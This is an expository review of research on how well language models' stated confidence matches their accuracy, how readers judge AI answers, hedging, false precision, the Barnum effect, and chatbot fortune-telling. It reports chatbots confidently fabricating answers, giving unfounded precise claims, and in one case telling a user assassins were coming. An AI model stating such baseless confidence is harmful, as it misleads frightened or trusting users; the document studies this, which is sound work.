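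Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, tested OLMo-3 7B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B. They asked about common facts, true but implausible facts, obvious inventions, plausible inventions such as a syndrome with a made-up name, and things no model could have information about, such as what is in the next room. Stated confidence was highest when the models made up answers about the plausible inventions. The AUC ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, which means that a wrong answer usually came with higher stated confidence than a right one. Someone who relied on stated confidence to decide which answers to believe would have done worse than chance.

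Every model in these two audits has at most 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Commercial chatbots usually run on much larger models, and larger models tend to do better.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Within each generation of a company's models, the larger one was better calibrated. But five of the 15 scored worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among Google's newest. It scored 0.367.

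More recent models also vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited AI agents on question answering, with the relevant evidence either clearly presented or buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its answers fell in the 90–100% confidence band, so a reader could hardly use its stated confidence to spot the wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clear and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

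On trivia, a model's stated confidence can be a very good guide to whether its answer is right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash on 99 questions. Each model made fewer than ten mistakes, so these figures are imprecise, but they are far from the inverted pattern in the small models.

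Meyer and colleagues also asked each model the same questions three more times, as a cautious user might. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, all three new attempts gave the same wrong answer. Consistency can therefore reassure a user about a mistake the model makes every time.

How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the model. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an extreme case, in which Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches in a drawing game. It identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right.

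Stronger models are generally better calibrated, and the best are now about as well calibrated as a careful person on some tests. But a user can't assume that a confident answer comes from a well-calibrated model, or that good calibration on trivia carries over to harder subjects.

### What readers think the model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' impressions. The researchers showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of internal confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

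| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, but little of this information reached the readers. Readers generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better than anyone else at judging the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

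A second set of experiments varied the length and wording of the explanations. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. A third kind of response gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People believed the long explanations most and the answers without explanations least. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (AUC 0.54) than with none (0.57).

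Longer answers may be less likely to be true, contrary to the readers' instinct. Mason and Anand found that made-up answers from their small models tended to be wordier than true ones, though length was only a weak sign of fabrication (AUC 0.63).

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model's explanations sound more confident than its internal probabilities warrant. The first is that companies train models on people's choices between replies, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. The second is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. The experiments did not test either possibility.

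Readers respond strongly to explicit statements of confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people in a simulated trivia task would rely on an answer introduced by various phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". The rate was also 68% after the neutral "I would answer it's", so an answer with no stated confidence was about as persuasive as a fairly sure one.

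People may also read confidence into a machine's behaviour when it states none. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, people watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Observers thought the robot was more confident, even though the same rules generated both sets of choices, with the same accuracy and response times.

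The difference persisted when the researchers called the machine a "computer algorithm" and when the task was a general-knowledge quiz, but it shrank when the task was recognising emotions. A final experiment traced the effect to people's prior beliefs about what humans and machines can do. If the effect extends to chatbots, "there is a tracker in your car" may sound surer from a chatbot than from a friend. The difference may be smaller for "your sister resents you", which is a claim about emotions. Colombatto and Fleming tested neither sentence, and the agents in their experiments made choices instead of holding conversations.

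### When confidence labels help and when they mislead

If readers respond to stated confidence, accurate confidence labels should help them and inaccurate ones should harm them. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested both predictions in one experiment, reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* and presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw advice from what looked like an AI system, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on half of the puzzles.

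On eight puzzles, the confidence labels matched the quality of the advice, with high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on these. On seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five had the medium label. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

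Misleading confidence labels made people more likely to accept wrong advice and to reject right advice. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an index of how often people abandoned a right answer for wrong advice, compared with how often they kept their answer. A value of 1 means the two were equally common. The index was 0.14 when the wrong advice carried low confidence and 0.46 when it carried high confidence. For people who started with a wrong answer, a similar index compared how often they rejected right advice with how often they accepted it. It was about 0.5 when the right advice carried high confidence and about 6 when it carried low confidence, so people rejected most of the right advice that was labeled low confidence.

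Participants also rated confident advice as more useful than advice with low confidence (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence label was accurate made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). A company that judged its chatbot by how useful people found each answer would therefore have some incentive to make it sound confident.

An AI's stated confidence can influence people after the conversation ends. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reviews research in which people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and stayed there when they went back to deciding alone. Someone who reads a very confident reply may keep some of that confidence without remembering where it came from.

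### What hedges achieve and what they cost

In September 2023, researchers tested whether hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" reduce over-trust in AI. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let everyone search the internet or use any other source. One group had no AI. The others saw replies from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot, and they were right on four of the eight questions. For two of the AI groups, half of the replies opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but it seems").

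| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The first-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by more than chance would readily explain. The impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but those differences could have been due to chance. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI answered 64.7% correctly, compared with 33.0% for people who saw the AI's wrong answers without hedges.

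Hedges also make people less accurate when the AI is right. In a comparison of hedged and unhedged replies within the same groups, first-person hedges reduced accuracy on these questions from 92.2% to 89.2%, and impersonal hedges reduced it from 94.8% to 83.1%. When the AI was wrong, first-person hedges raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and impersonal hedges raised it from 32.8% to 48.0%. The gains were larger than the losses, but the AI was wrong half the time. If it were right nine times in ten, the same hedges could easily reduce accuracy overall.

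The researchers assigned the hedges without regard to whether the reply was right, so a hedge could only make people more careful in general. Hedges that appear more often on wrong replies should help more. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with their own data by keeping only the judgments people had made when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the truth, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace the answers they now rightly doubted.

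Most participants in the medical experiment thought the system hedged because it couldn't answer the question, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. A user who believes one of those explanations may discount the hedge entirely.

### Why private life is the hardest case

All of these measurements need an answer key. So does any training meant to match a model's confidence to the facts, because someone has to mark the answers before they can reward the right level of confidence. Answer keys exist for trivia and logic puzzles, but no company has one for whether somebody is following a particular user.

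Mason and Anand prove a general version of this problem. Suppose two users type identical accounts of a man in a grey van. The man is following one of them and has never noticed the other. The model tells both, "yes, he is following you". A grader who can read the conversations but can't investigate the van gives both replies the same reward. Training then changes the model in the same way in both cases, so the model cannot learn to say yes to the first user and hold back with the second.

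The proof assumes that checking the claim takes more resources than the grader has. Mason and Anand apply it mainly to checks on models already in use, since graders who prepare training data may have more time and information. But more time would seldom help with the van unless the grader could send someone to look.

Training can still teach a model to tell both users that it has no way of knowing. That reply is correct in both cases because it describes the model's access to the facts, and it can be graded without knowing anything about the van. Some evidence suggests that current models have partly learned this. A quarter of the questions in ConfidenceBench could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models mostly gave 25% as their confidence, which matches a pure guess among four options. Even the small models in Mason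 and Anand's audit were less sure about private and future matters than about plausible things that had been made up.

This is encouraging, but the tests used short, neutral questions that requested a number. A frightened user tells a detailed story and asks what it means, usually without asking for a probability. "Why did the man in the grey van follow me home?" assumes that the man followed the user, much as a question about an invented syndrome assumes that the syndrome exists, and the small models were most confident on questions about invented syndromes. Stronger models may handle such questions better, but neither audit tested questions about a user's own safety.

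When a claim is about a private matter, readers also often have little to judge it by except how confident it sounds. By contrast, someone who doubts confident advice about a logic puzzle can work through the puzzle again, and the medical participants could search the internet.

### Exact figures and the appearance of access

False precision means giving exact details or percentages for something that cannot be known from the available information. "Someone may be watching the house" is vague, but "There is an 87% chance that two men are watching the house, probably in shifts that change at 11 p.m." sounds like a report from someone who has gone outside to look.

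When a human witness gives details, that is some evidence that they saw what happened. Suppose that 60% of people who saw a car give its exact time of arrival, and only 6% of people who didn't see it invent one. People who saw the car are then ten times as likely to give an exact time, so a listener is right to take it seriously. A chatbot with only the user's account to go on can write an exact time as easily as it can write "late". Neither a bare "yes" from the chatbot nor a time that the user never mentioned is evidence of a car, but a reader who judges the chatbot like a human witness will treat the time as strong evidence.

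Meyer and colleagues warn that users may over-trust a precise number even when a model is well calibrated on average, but they did not test this on people. The closest evidence is that longer explanations raise belief without improving judgment, but length only partly reflects detail. None of these experiments presented the same unfounded claim both as "probably" and as "87%", so the size of the effect is unknown.

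A model's stated confidence can change with the wording of the question, even when the question has a known answer. Meyer and colleagues kept each trivia answer fixed and asked the model for its confidence again in different words, for instance by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracting it from 100%. The figures moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and for between 4% and 9% of answers, the rewording alone moved the figure across the 80% mark. Both models' figures were otherwise good guides to which trivia answers were right.

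## Why statements about oneself feel accurate

Even a vague, hesitant statement can convince people if it seems to describe them. The personal validation effect is the tendency to rate vague or generic statements as accurate descriptions of oneself. Psychologists also call it the Forer effect, after Bertram Forer, who demonstrated it on his students, or the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who tried to offer something for everybody.

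### One sketch for 39 students

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes an experiment in which Forer gave his introductory psychology class a personality test that covered hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, each of the 39 students received a personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. He used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students apart so that they wouldn't see each other's sketches.

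The students rated the test and the sketch from 0 to 5, then marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. The test averaged 4.31 and the sketch 4.26. On average, students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements, though they accepted some much more often than others.

| Statement (paraphrased) | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| You tend to criticise yourself | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You sometimes seriously doubt your decisions | 38 | 0 | 1 |
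| You seem controlled but are insecure inside | 35 | 3 | 1 |
| You have a lot of ability that you don't use | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| You have had problems with your sexual adjustment | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Some of your hopes are unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

Most people do criticise themselves, and Forer did not dispute this. He argued that a statement true of nearly everyone cannot distinguish one person from another, so a person's agreement with it is no evidence that the test works. If a genuine test always produced statements that its taker accepted, agreement would be only 39/38, or about 1.03, times as likely with it as with Forer's sham test, in which 38 of 39 students agreed that they criticised themselves. Agreement with the statement about unrealistic hopes would be better evidence, with a ratio of up to 3.25, but only 12 students agreed with it.

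Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but not the test. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that once people agree with a sketch to some minimum degree, they accept all of it, and then also accept the test that supposedly produced it. Similarly, if a chatbot makes a few apt remarks about someone's character, that person might also believe what it says about matters it has no information on.

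Three weeks later, Forer asked the 32 students present to write down the ratings they remembered giving the sketch. Eight remembered a lower rating than they had given, and none remembered a higher one. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem. If he was right, people who were fooled by a machine may later understate how much they believed it.

*Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (Gonthier and Thomassin, 2024) describes a similar demonstration on a much larger scale. Across five cohorts, 2,269 psychology undergraduates took a short fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% said they would use it as psychologists. These figures measure students' faith in the test, not how well they thought the feedback fitted them, so they replicate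 only part of Forer's result. Some of the approval may also reflect students' trust in any test their department gives them.

### How the reader supplies the fit

In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) reviewed the experiments that followed Forer's. They argue that people accept many of these statements because the statements do fit and because people have nothing to compare them with, rather than out of gullibility.

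A typical personality sketch leaves the reader to fill in the details. Someone who reads that she sometimes doubts her decisions may remember a job she turned down or a message she regretted sending. The statement then seems specific and personal, although the details came from her own memory. Some statements cover opposite traits, such as being outgoing at some times and reserved at others. Almost anyone can remember examples of both, and no memory could contradict the claim.

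The reader also sees how well the sketch fits her, but not how well it would fit someone else. In several experiments that Dickson and Kelly describe, people rated a generic sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general. Most studies also found that people rated the same sketch as more accurate when told it was written specifically for them than when told it was generally true of people. This impression can persist after people learn that everyone received the same text. In Cal State Fullerton's *The Barnum Effect*, a teacher who ran the demonstration reports that one student would invariably object that the high rating was right, because the whole class had received "MY description".

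People can notice that a sketch is generic if asked the right question. In a 1977 experiment by Greene, students rated a generic sketch as accurate but recognised that it would describe their classmates equally well. Harris and Greene later compared a generic sketch with students' real results on an established personality test. Students thought the generic sketch was less specific to them but more accurate. A real result is more likely to contain something the reader rejects, so a vague sketch has an advantage if approval is the only measure of success.

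Dickson and Kelly warn that clients' praise may encourage psychologists to write vaguely. Companies that train chatbots on users' ratings could be encouraging vague writing too, although none of these experiments tested that.

Finally, people may forget or excuse the statements that don't fit. The classroom experiments provide less evidence for this step, because students usually rated their sketches within minutes. The step is easier to observe when a machine gives a series of readings and some are plainly wrong.

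### What a measuring device adds

A computer printout alone seems to add little to how accurate a sketch feels. Dickson and Kelly describe two experiments in which people rated a sketch about equally accurate whether it appeared to be computer-generated or handwritten. But a printout shows only a result, while a gauge that moves as someone types gives the impression that the machine is detecting something.

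Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, built a gauge called the E-meter. They asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, and told them that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative the writing was. In fact, the gauge moved at random whenever someone typed a word of more than four characters. Because it did not move for short words such as "the" and "is", it seemed to respond only to words that mattered.

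The median rating for accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several people had tested the gauge, but their tests were too weak to expose it. One typed "father" and "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and took this as a sign that it recognised good things. If each word had an even chance of moving the gauge up, it would rise both times in a quarter of such tests.

When the gauge was wrong, people often made excuses for it. One wrote that they "did not give it enough to work with". Another thought their writing should have been rated neutral or slightly negative, but noted that the week had been emotionally hard, as if the gauge had picked up their real mood despite the text. People could therefore count a reading in the gauge's favour whether or not it matched their writing.

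The experiment had only 12 participants, four of whom the researchers knew, so it is weak evidence of how common such reactions are. It also had no group that saw the gauge without being told about an intelligent algorithm, so it can't show how much the description mattered.

Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, provide a better comparison. They showed 64 people feedback from a sensor that measured the electrical activity of their skin. The system presented the data as a sign of being "alert and engaged" or "stressed", or without interpretation. These labels significantly changed how people judged their own emotions. Some people overrode their own impressions because they believed the system had privileged information about what they felt.

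Unlike the E-meter, this sensor measured something real. The skin's electrical activity rises with arousal, but this happens in both excitement and fear, so the activity alone can't show which one someone is feeling. The researchers supplied the interpretation, and people accepted it along with the measurement. A chatbot connected to a smartwatch could cause the same mistake if it correctly reported a fast heartbeat and then told the user that they were afraid of their husband.

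This kind of influence can occur without a device. Dickson and Kelly cite a 1974 experiment in which people read an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and in liking for change. Those who read that they were high later rated themselves higher on these traits. Being told something about themselves can thus change how people describe themselves, which is what they would use to check whether the statement is accurate.

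### When people cannot feel the answer

People have at least some direct knowledge of their mood, but none of how much of the night they spent in REM sleep, the stage in which most vivid dreams occur, so they have little reason to reject a false figure. Draganich and Erdal (2014) relied on this lack of knowledge in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, which reports two studies with 164 participants. Participants said how well they had slept, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to be told that they had slept well or badly, or to a control group. The researchers told those in the "slept well" group that they had spent 28.7% of their sleep in REM and that this was above average. On some tests of thinking, though not all, scores followed the invented result instead of the participants' own account of the night.

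That claim is stronger than the ones about mood because it concerns what people could do, not only what they said about themselves. PsyPost's *Think positively about sleep by all means* argues that the study has many holes and notes that lost sleep also affects stress hormones, metabolism and immunity. Other researchers found that sham sleep feedback changed how people judged their daytime symptoms but did not reliably change their performance on a vigilance test. The effect on how people judge themselves therefore looks better established than the effect on how they perform.

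Bad news about sleep also seems to affect some people more than others. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of Sleep Can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia*, gave 22 people with insomnia positive or negative feedback about their sleep. After negative feedback, they had more negative thoughts, were sleepier and monitored themselves more for signs of poor sleep. But *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, a pilot study of healthy sleepers, found that falsely telling people they had slept poorly affected neither their mental arousal before sleep nor their own reports of how continuously they slept.

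The insomnia experiment measured the day and the pilot measured the following night, so the pilot was not a repeat, and a pilot can easily miss a small effect. But the two results fit the idea that an unwelcome reading affects people more if they already worry about its subject. They also suggest how such a reading could seem to confirm itself, since someone who watches all day for signs of tiredness will probably find some and may take them as proof that the device was right.

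### Fortunes from a chatbot

A chatbot can combine generic statements with details the user has typed. Many people in China have used one this way to tell their fortunes. For *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments from the social media platform Xiaohongshu about fortune-telling with DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. They also interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. Besides general readings, people asked mostly about love, work and exams.

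Many users enter the year, month, day and hour of their birth and tell the model to act as a master of *Bazi*, a traditional system for reading a person's fate from these details. The birth date gives the model no information about whether a former boyfriend will get in touch.

About 43% of the posts and comments expressed belief in the readings, 18% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. These figures can't be used to estimate belief among Chinese users in general, because people with no interest in fortune-telling rarely comment on such posts, and an accurate prediction makes a better story than a dull or wrong one. Another DeepSeek model classified the comments, and its agreement with human coders was only moderate to substantial.

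Users mainly judged accuracy by whether a reading matched their lives. One was impressed that DeepSeek had suggested careers in finance and social media, because she was studying financial management and ran new media for her student council. Another was amazed that it "knew" about a change of schools in fourth grade. The number of people who asked explains this match better than the personal validation effect does, because the detail is not vague. If DeepSeek told 10,000 users that they had changed schools at about that age, and this was true of one in 50, 200 people would have a surprisingly accurate reading to post about.

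Some predictions are hard to prove wrong. One interviewee's boyfriend regularly drew tarot cards and asked DeepSeek whether he had committed any traffic violations that day. Sometimes it answered that he was fine, and sometimes that the police might have spotted him but couldn't be bothered to write a ticket. If no ticket arrived, either answer seemed correct. It also sometimes firmly predicted a ticket, which he could have checked, but the couple remembered the readings as almost always right.

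Users were better at noticing errors when a prediction came with a date. One complained on 8 April that a job offer had not come, although DeepSeek had predicted it would arrive by 7 April. Others doubted the readings after getting three different answers to the same question. But many treated agreement between repeated readings, or between different chatbots, as a sign of accuracy, although all the readings were based on the same birth date.

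*Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at why people ask again, drawing on interviews with 22 users and an analysis of 1,842 posts and interactions. Some people wanted comfort and reworded the question until they got it. A 52-year-old businessman said he made the AI tell his fortune "again and again until I'm happy with it". Another user repeated a question until the answer felt right or believable. A third consulted the AI after making important decisions, to reassure himself whenever he had doubts.

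This way of asking almost guarantees a satisfying result. Suppose each reading has a 30% chance of seeming right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k readings seems right is

1 − 0.7ᵏ

which is 30% for one reading and 83% for five. Someone who stops at the first reading that seems right will always finish with one that does, and its apparent accuracy reveals only that they kept going. They would get a fairer impression by counting all the readings, including the ones they rejected.

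Some people ask again without fooling themselves. Ling and colleagues found that people facing major decisions tended to be cautious and to treat the AI as one more opinion. One student Li and colleagues interviewed said the readings made her less anxious about an entrance exam, although she didn't believe them. But when people do want the truth, being able to get another answer easily helps them avoid an unwelcome one.

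### Would anyone accept a threat this way?

There is good evidence that people accept favourable descriptions of themselves more readily than unfavourable ones. Dickson and Kelly reach this conclusion, and the one experiment they found that reported no difference used a questionable measure. Ling and colleagues likewise cite research in which people selectively accepted positive predictions from AI. One could therefore object that the personal validation effect should make people less likely to believe frightening claims, such as Grok telling Adam Hourican that assassins were coming.

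Flattery may be only part of the reason, however. When researchers make a sketch less favourable, they usually also make it true of fewer people. "You enjoy hurting your friends" is both more insulting and less often correct than "you are loyal to your friends", so people may reject it because it is false. Nearly all of Forer's students agreed that they criticised themselves, doubted their decisions and felt insecure, and these were the statements they accepted most often. An unwelcome statement can be widely accepted if it describes a common worry.

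Admitting to self-doubt is very different from believing in a hidden enemy. The classroom experiments tested descriptions of personality, not claims that someone was in danger, so any explanation of how the same process could make a threat believable is partly a guess.

A threatening statement most plausibly feels accurate because it explains events that already trouble someone. A man who has had two silent phone calls and seen the same van twice may be partly relieved to be told "someone is taking an interest in your movements", because it connects events that had made no sense. The statement is also general enough that almost anyone could find something in their life to match it. Most people could remember seeing the same car twice if they tried, and a frightened person will try harder.

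A false warning of danger may persuade people more when it explains events that already worry them. Nobody has tested this yet, but two findings offer some indirect support. In the insomnia experiment, bad news made people who already slept badly monitor themselves more. Ling and colleagues also observed an exchange on Cece, a Chinese fortune-telling app, under a post about an unfavourable alignment of Venus and the Moon. Users described feeling hurt by people they liked, and one called the reading "incredibly accurate", though it was unwelcome, because something similar had happened to her that day and the reading explained how she felt.

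The source also matters, and the evidence on this is more direct. Dickson and Kelly found that people accepted unfavourable sketches more readily from someone of high status, but status made little difference to favourable ones. In 1984, Baillargeon and Danis predicted that a computer's prestige would have the same effect, but found no evidence that it did. Their computer only printed a sketch, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that has answered someone's questions correctly for months.

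Pleasant statements may also make people more likely to believe unpleasant ones. In several experiments reviewed by Dickson and Kelly, people had more faith in both a test and its interpreter after receiving feedback about their personality. Someone whom a chatbot has described as unusually perceptive may therefore be more likely to believe it when it later warns them about a colleague. This effect on later warnings lacks experimental support. Some threats may even flatter people directly, since being followed suggests that they are important, but this too is conjecture.

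The cost of ignoring a real danger gives people another reason to take a warning seriously, even if they think it is probably false. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth taking when

p × L > C

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.3% chance that someone has hidden a tracker in her car, and she values avoiding the harm at £100,000. A mechanic's inspection costs £100, which is worth paying if the probability is above 0.1%, so she should have the car inspected. Moving house would cost £10,000, which is worth paying only if the probability is above 10%, so she should stay where she is.

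Her decision to pay for the inspection is reasonable, but the probability stays at 0.3% until the mechanic has looked. She risks treating her own precautions as evidence, reasoning that she would not be checking her car unless something were wrong. The calculation explains why a sensible person might act on a weak warning, but the experiments on personality sketches and false readings did not test whether acting on a warning also makes people believe it.

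## Which people over-trust, and in what circumstances

Not everyone accepts a false reading, and even Forer's students varied in how much of the sketch they believed. Several researchers have looked for a trait that might separate believers from doubters.

### One invented prediction from three sources

For *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues recruited 300 people online and kept the 238 who finished and passed the attention checks. Participants gave their date, hour and place of birth and took a short personality test. They then played an investment game, spreading an imaginary $10,000 over high-, medium- and low-risk investments for ten rounds. The researchers told them that astrology, personality psychology and an AI would each use this information to predict how they would invest in future. In fact, the researchers had written the predictions beforehand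 and used ChatGPT to vary the wording.

Half of the participants read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse. Everyone received a prediction from each supposed source, in random order, and rated each prediction from 1 to 7 for validity (how convincing and accurate it seemed), personalisation, reliability and usefulness.

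The favourable AI prediction had an estimated validity score of 5.10 among women with a bachelor's degree, the statistical model's reference group. The astrology prediction scored 0.66 lower, and the one from personality psychology scored about the same as the AI's. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 lower than favourable ones whatever the source, which puts the unfavourable AI prediction at 3.91, just below the scale's midpoint of 4. People therefore found a flattering AI prediction fairly convincing and were roughly neutral about an unflattering one, which is broadly consistent with the personal validation effect.

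Participants also rated the favourable AI prediction higher for how well it fitted them (about 5.3) than for the reliability of its source (4.2). People can evidently think a statement fits them while doubting the machine that produced it.

People who believed the prediction from one source tended to believe the others. With the measured traits held constant, each extra point of belief in the astrology prediction went with 0.31 points more belief in the AI's, and each extra point for personality psychology went with 0.46. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign of "rational superstition", a philosopher's term for quasi-superstitious faith in technology. But the sample predictions they print are identical after their opening lines. Someone who considers himself a rational investor would agree with all three, whatever he thinks of astrology, so the correlation is weak evidence that trust in AI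 works like trust in horoscopes.

### How much the traits mattered

Lee and colleagues report how much the validity rating changed per point on a trait scale. Some of these figures look tiny only because the scales are long, so the table converts them into the difference in rating between the lowest and highest scorers, and the difference made by one standard deviation. The converted figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

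| Characteristic | Range of scores | Change per point | Lowest to highest scorer | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paranormal belief | 15 to 95 | +0.02 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Favourable attitude to AI | 4 to 40 | +0.04 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Interest in one's own investing | 1 to 5 | +0.27 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Age in years | 19 to 75 | −0.02 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 1 to 7 | −0.15 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
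| Analytic thinking (could be chance) | −4.3 to 2.6 | +0.13 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Self-rated gullibility (could be chance) | 6 to 39 | −0.02 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

People at the two extremes differ widely, but few people are at either. A difference of one standard deviation in the trait with the largest effect shifted the rating by 0.4 points, a third of the difference between a favourable and an unfavourable prediction.

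Four of the 15 statements on the paranormal scale express common religious beliefs, such as belief in God and in heaven and hell. Someone who strongly agrees with those four and strongly disagrees with the rest scores 39 instead of 15, and the model predicts that this person will believe the AI's prediction about half a point more. The finding may therefore partly concern religious people who don't believe in psychics or in superstitions about black cats.

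Lee and colleagues expected analytic thinkers to find the AI more credible than astrology. They measured analytic thinking with trick questions and a questionnaire on how much people enjoy hard thinking, and found that it had no reliable effect on belief in any of the sources. Self-reported familiarity with AI made no reliable difference either. The result for gullibility is harder to interpret, because participants described their own gullibility just after rating the predictions and may not have wanted to admit they were easily fooled.

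These traits leave much of the difference between people unexplained. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, a thesis on the same data, Lee (2024) found that people's baseline ratings still varied with a standard deviation of 1.25 points after accounting for all of the traits. That is three times the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in paranormal belief. The results may be less certain than they look, because the statistical model's errors were correlated and Lee could not fully correct for this.

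The experiment measured what people said they believed, without requiring them to stake money on a prediction, and it covered only investing. It included no human financial adviser for comparison, so the results cannot show whether people would have believed one more than the AI. Participants also had some reason to believe the AI that they did not have for the horoscope. A real system could learn something about a person's appetite for risk from ten rounds of investment choices, and participants had no way of knowing that this one had ignored theirs.

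### Whether thinking harder protects people

Thinking style seems to matter more when researchers measure what people do with wrong answers. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Many could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

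Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following a wrong answer. In the first experiment, trust one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by 3.47, which would raise an 80% chance to about 93%. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test multiplied the odds by 0.23, which would lower an 80% chance to about 48%. In the second experiment, trust again predicted following wrong answers, but scores on the reasoning test did not.

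Shaw and Nave also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. In the first experiment, people with high scores consulted the AI less and got more puzzles right when the AI was wrong. But when they did consult it, they followed it about as readily as anyone else. Across all three experiments, high scorers were more likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one.

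Other studies found that need for cognition mattered less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser that argued for a right or a wrong answer. Participants whose need for cognition was one standard deviation higher were only 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that a favourable attitude to AI predicted whether people used it on a task, but need for cognition did not.

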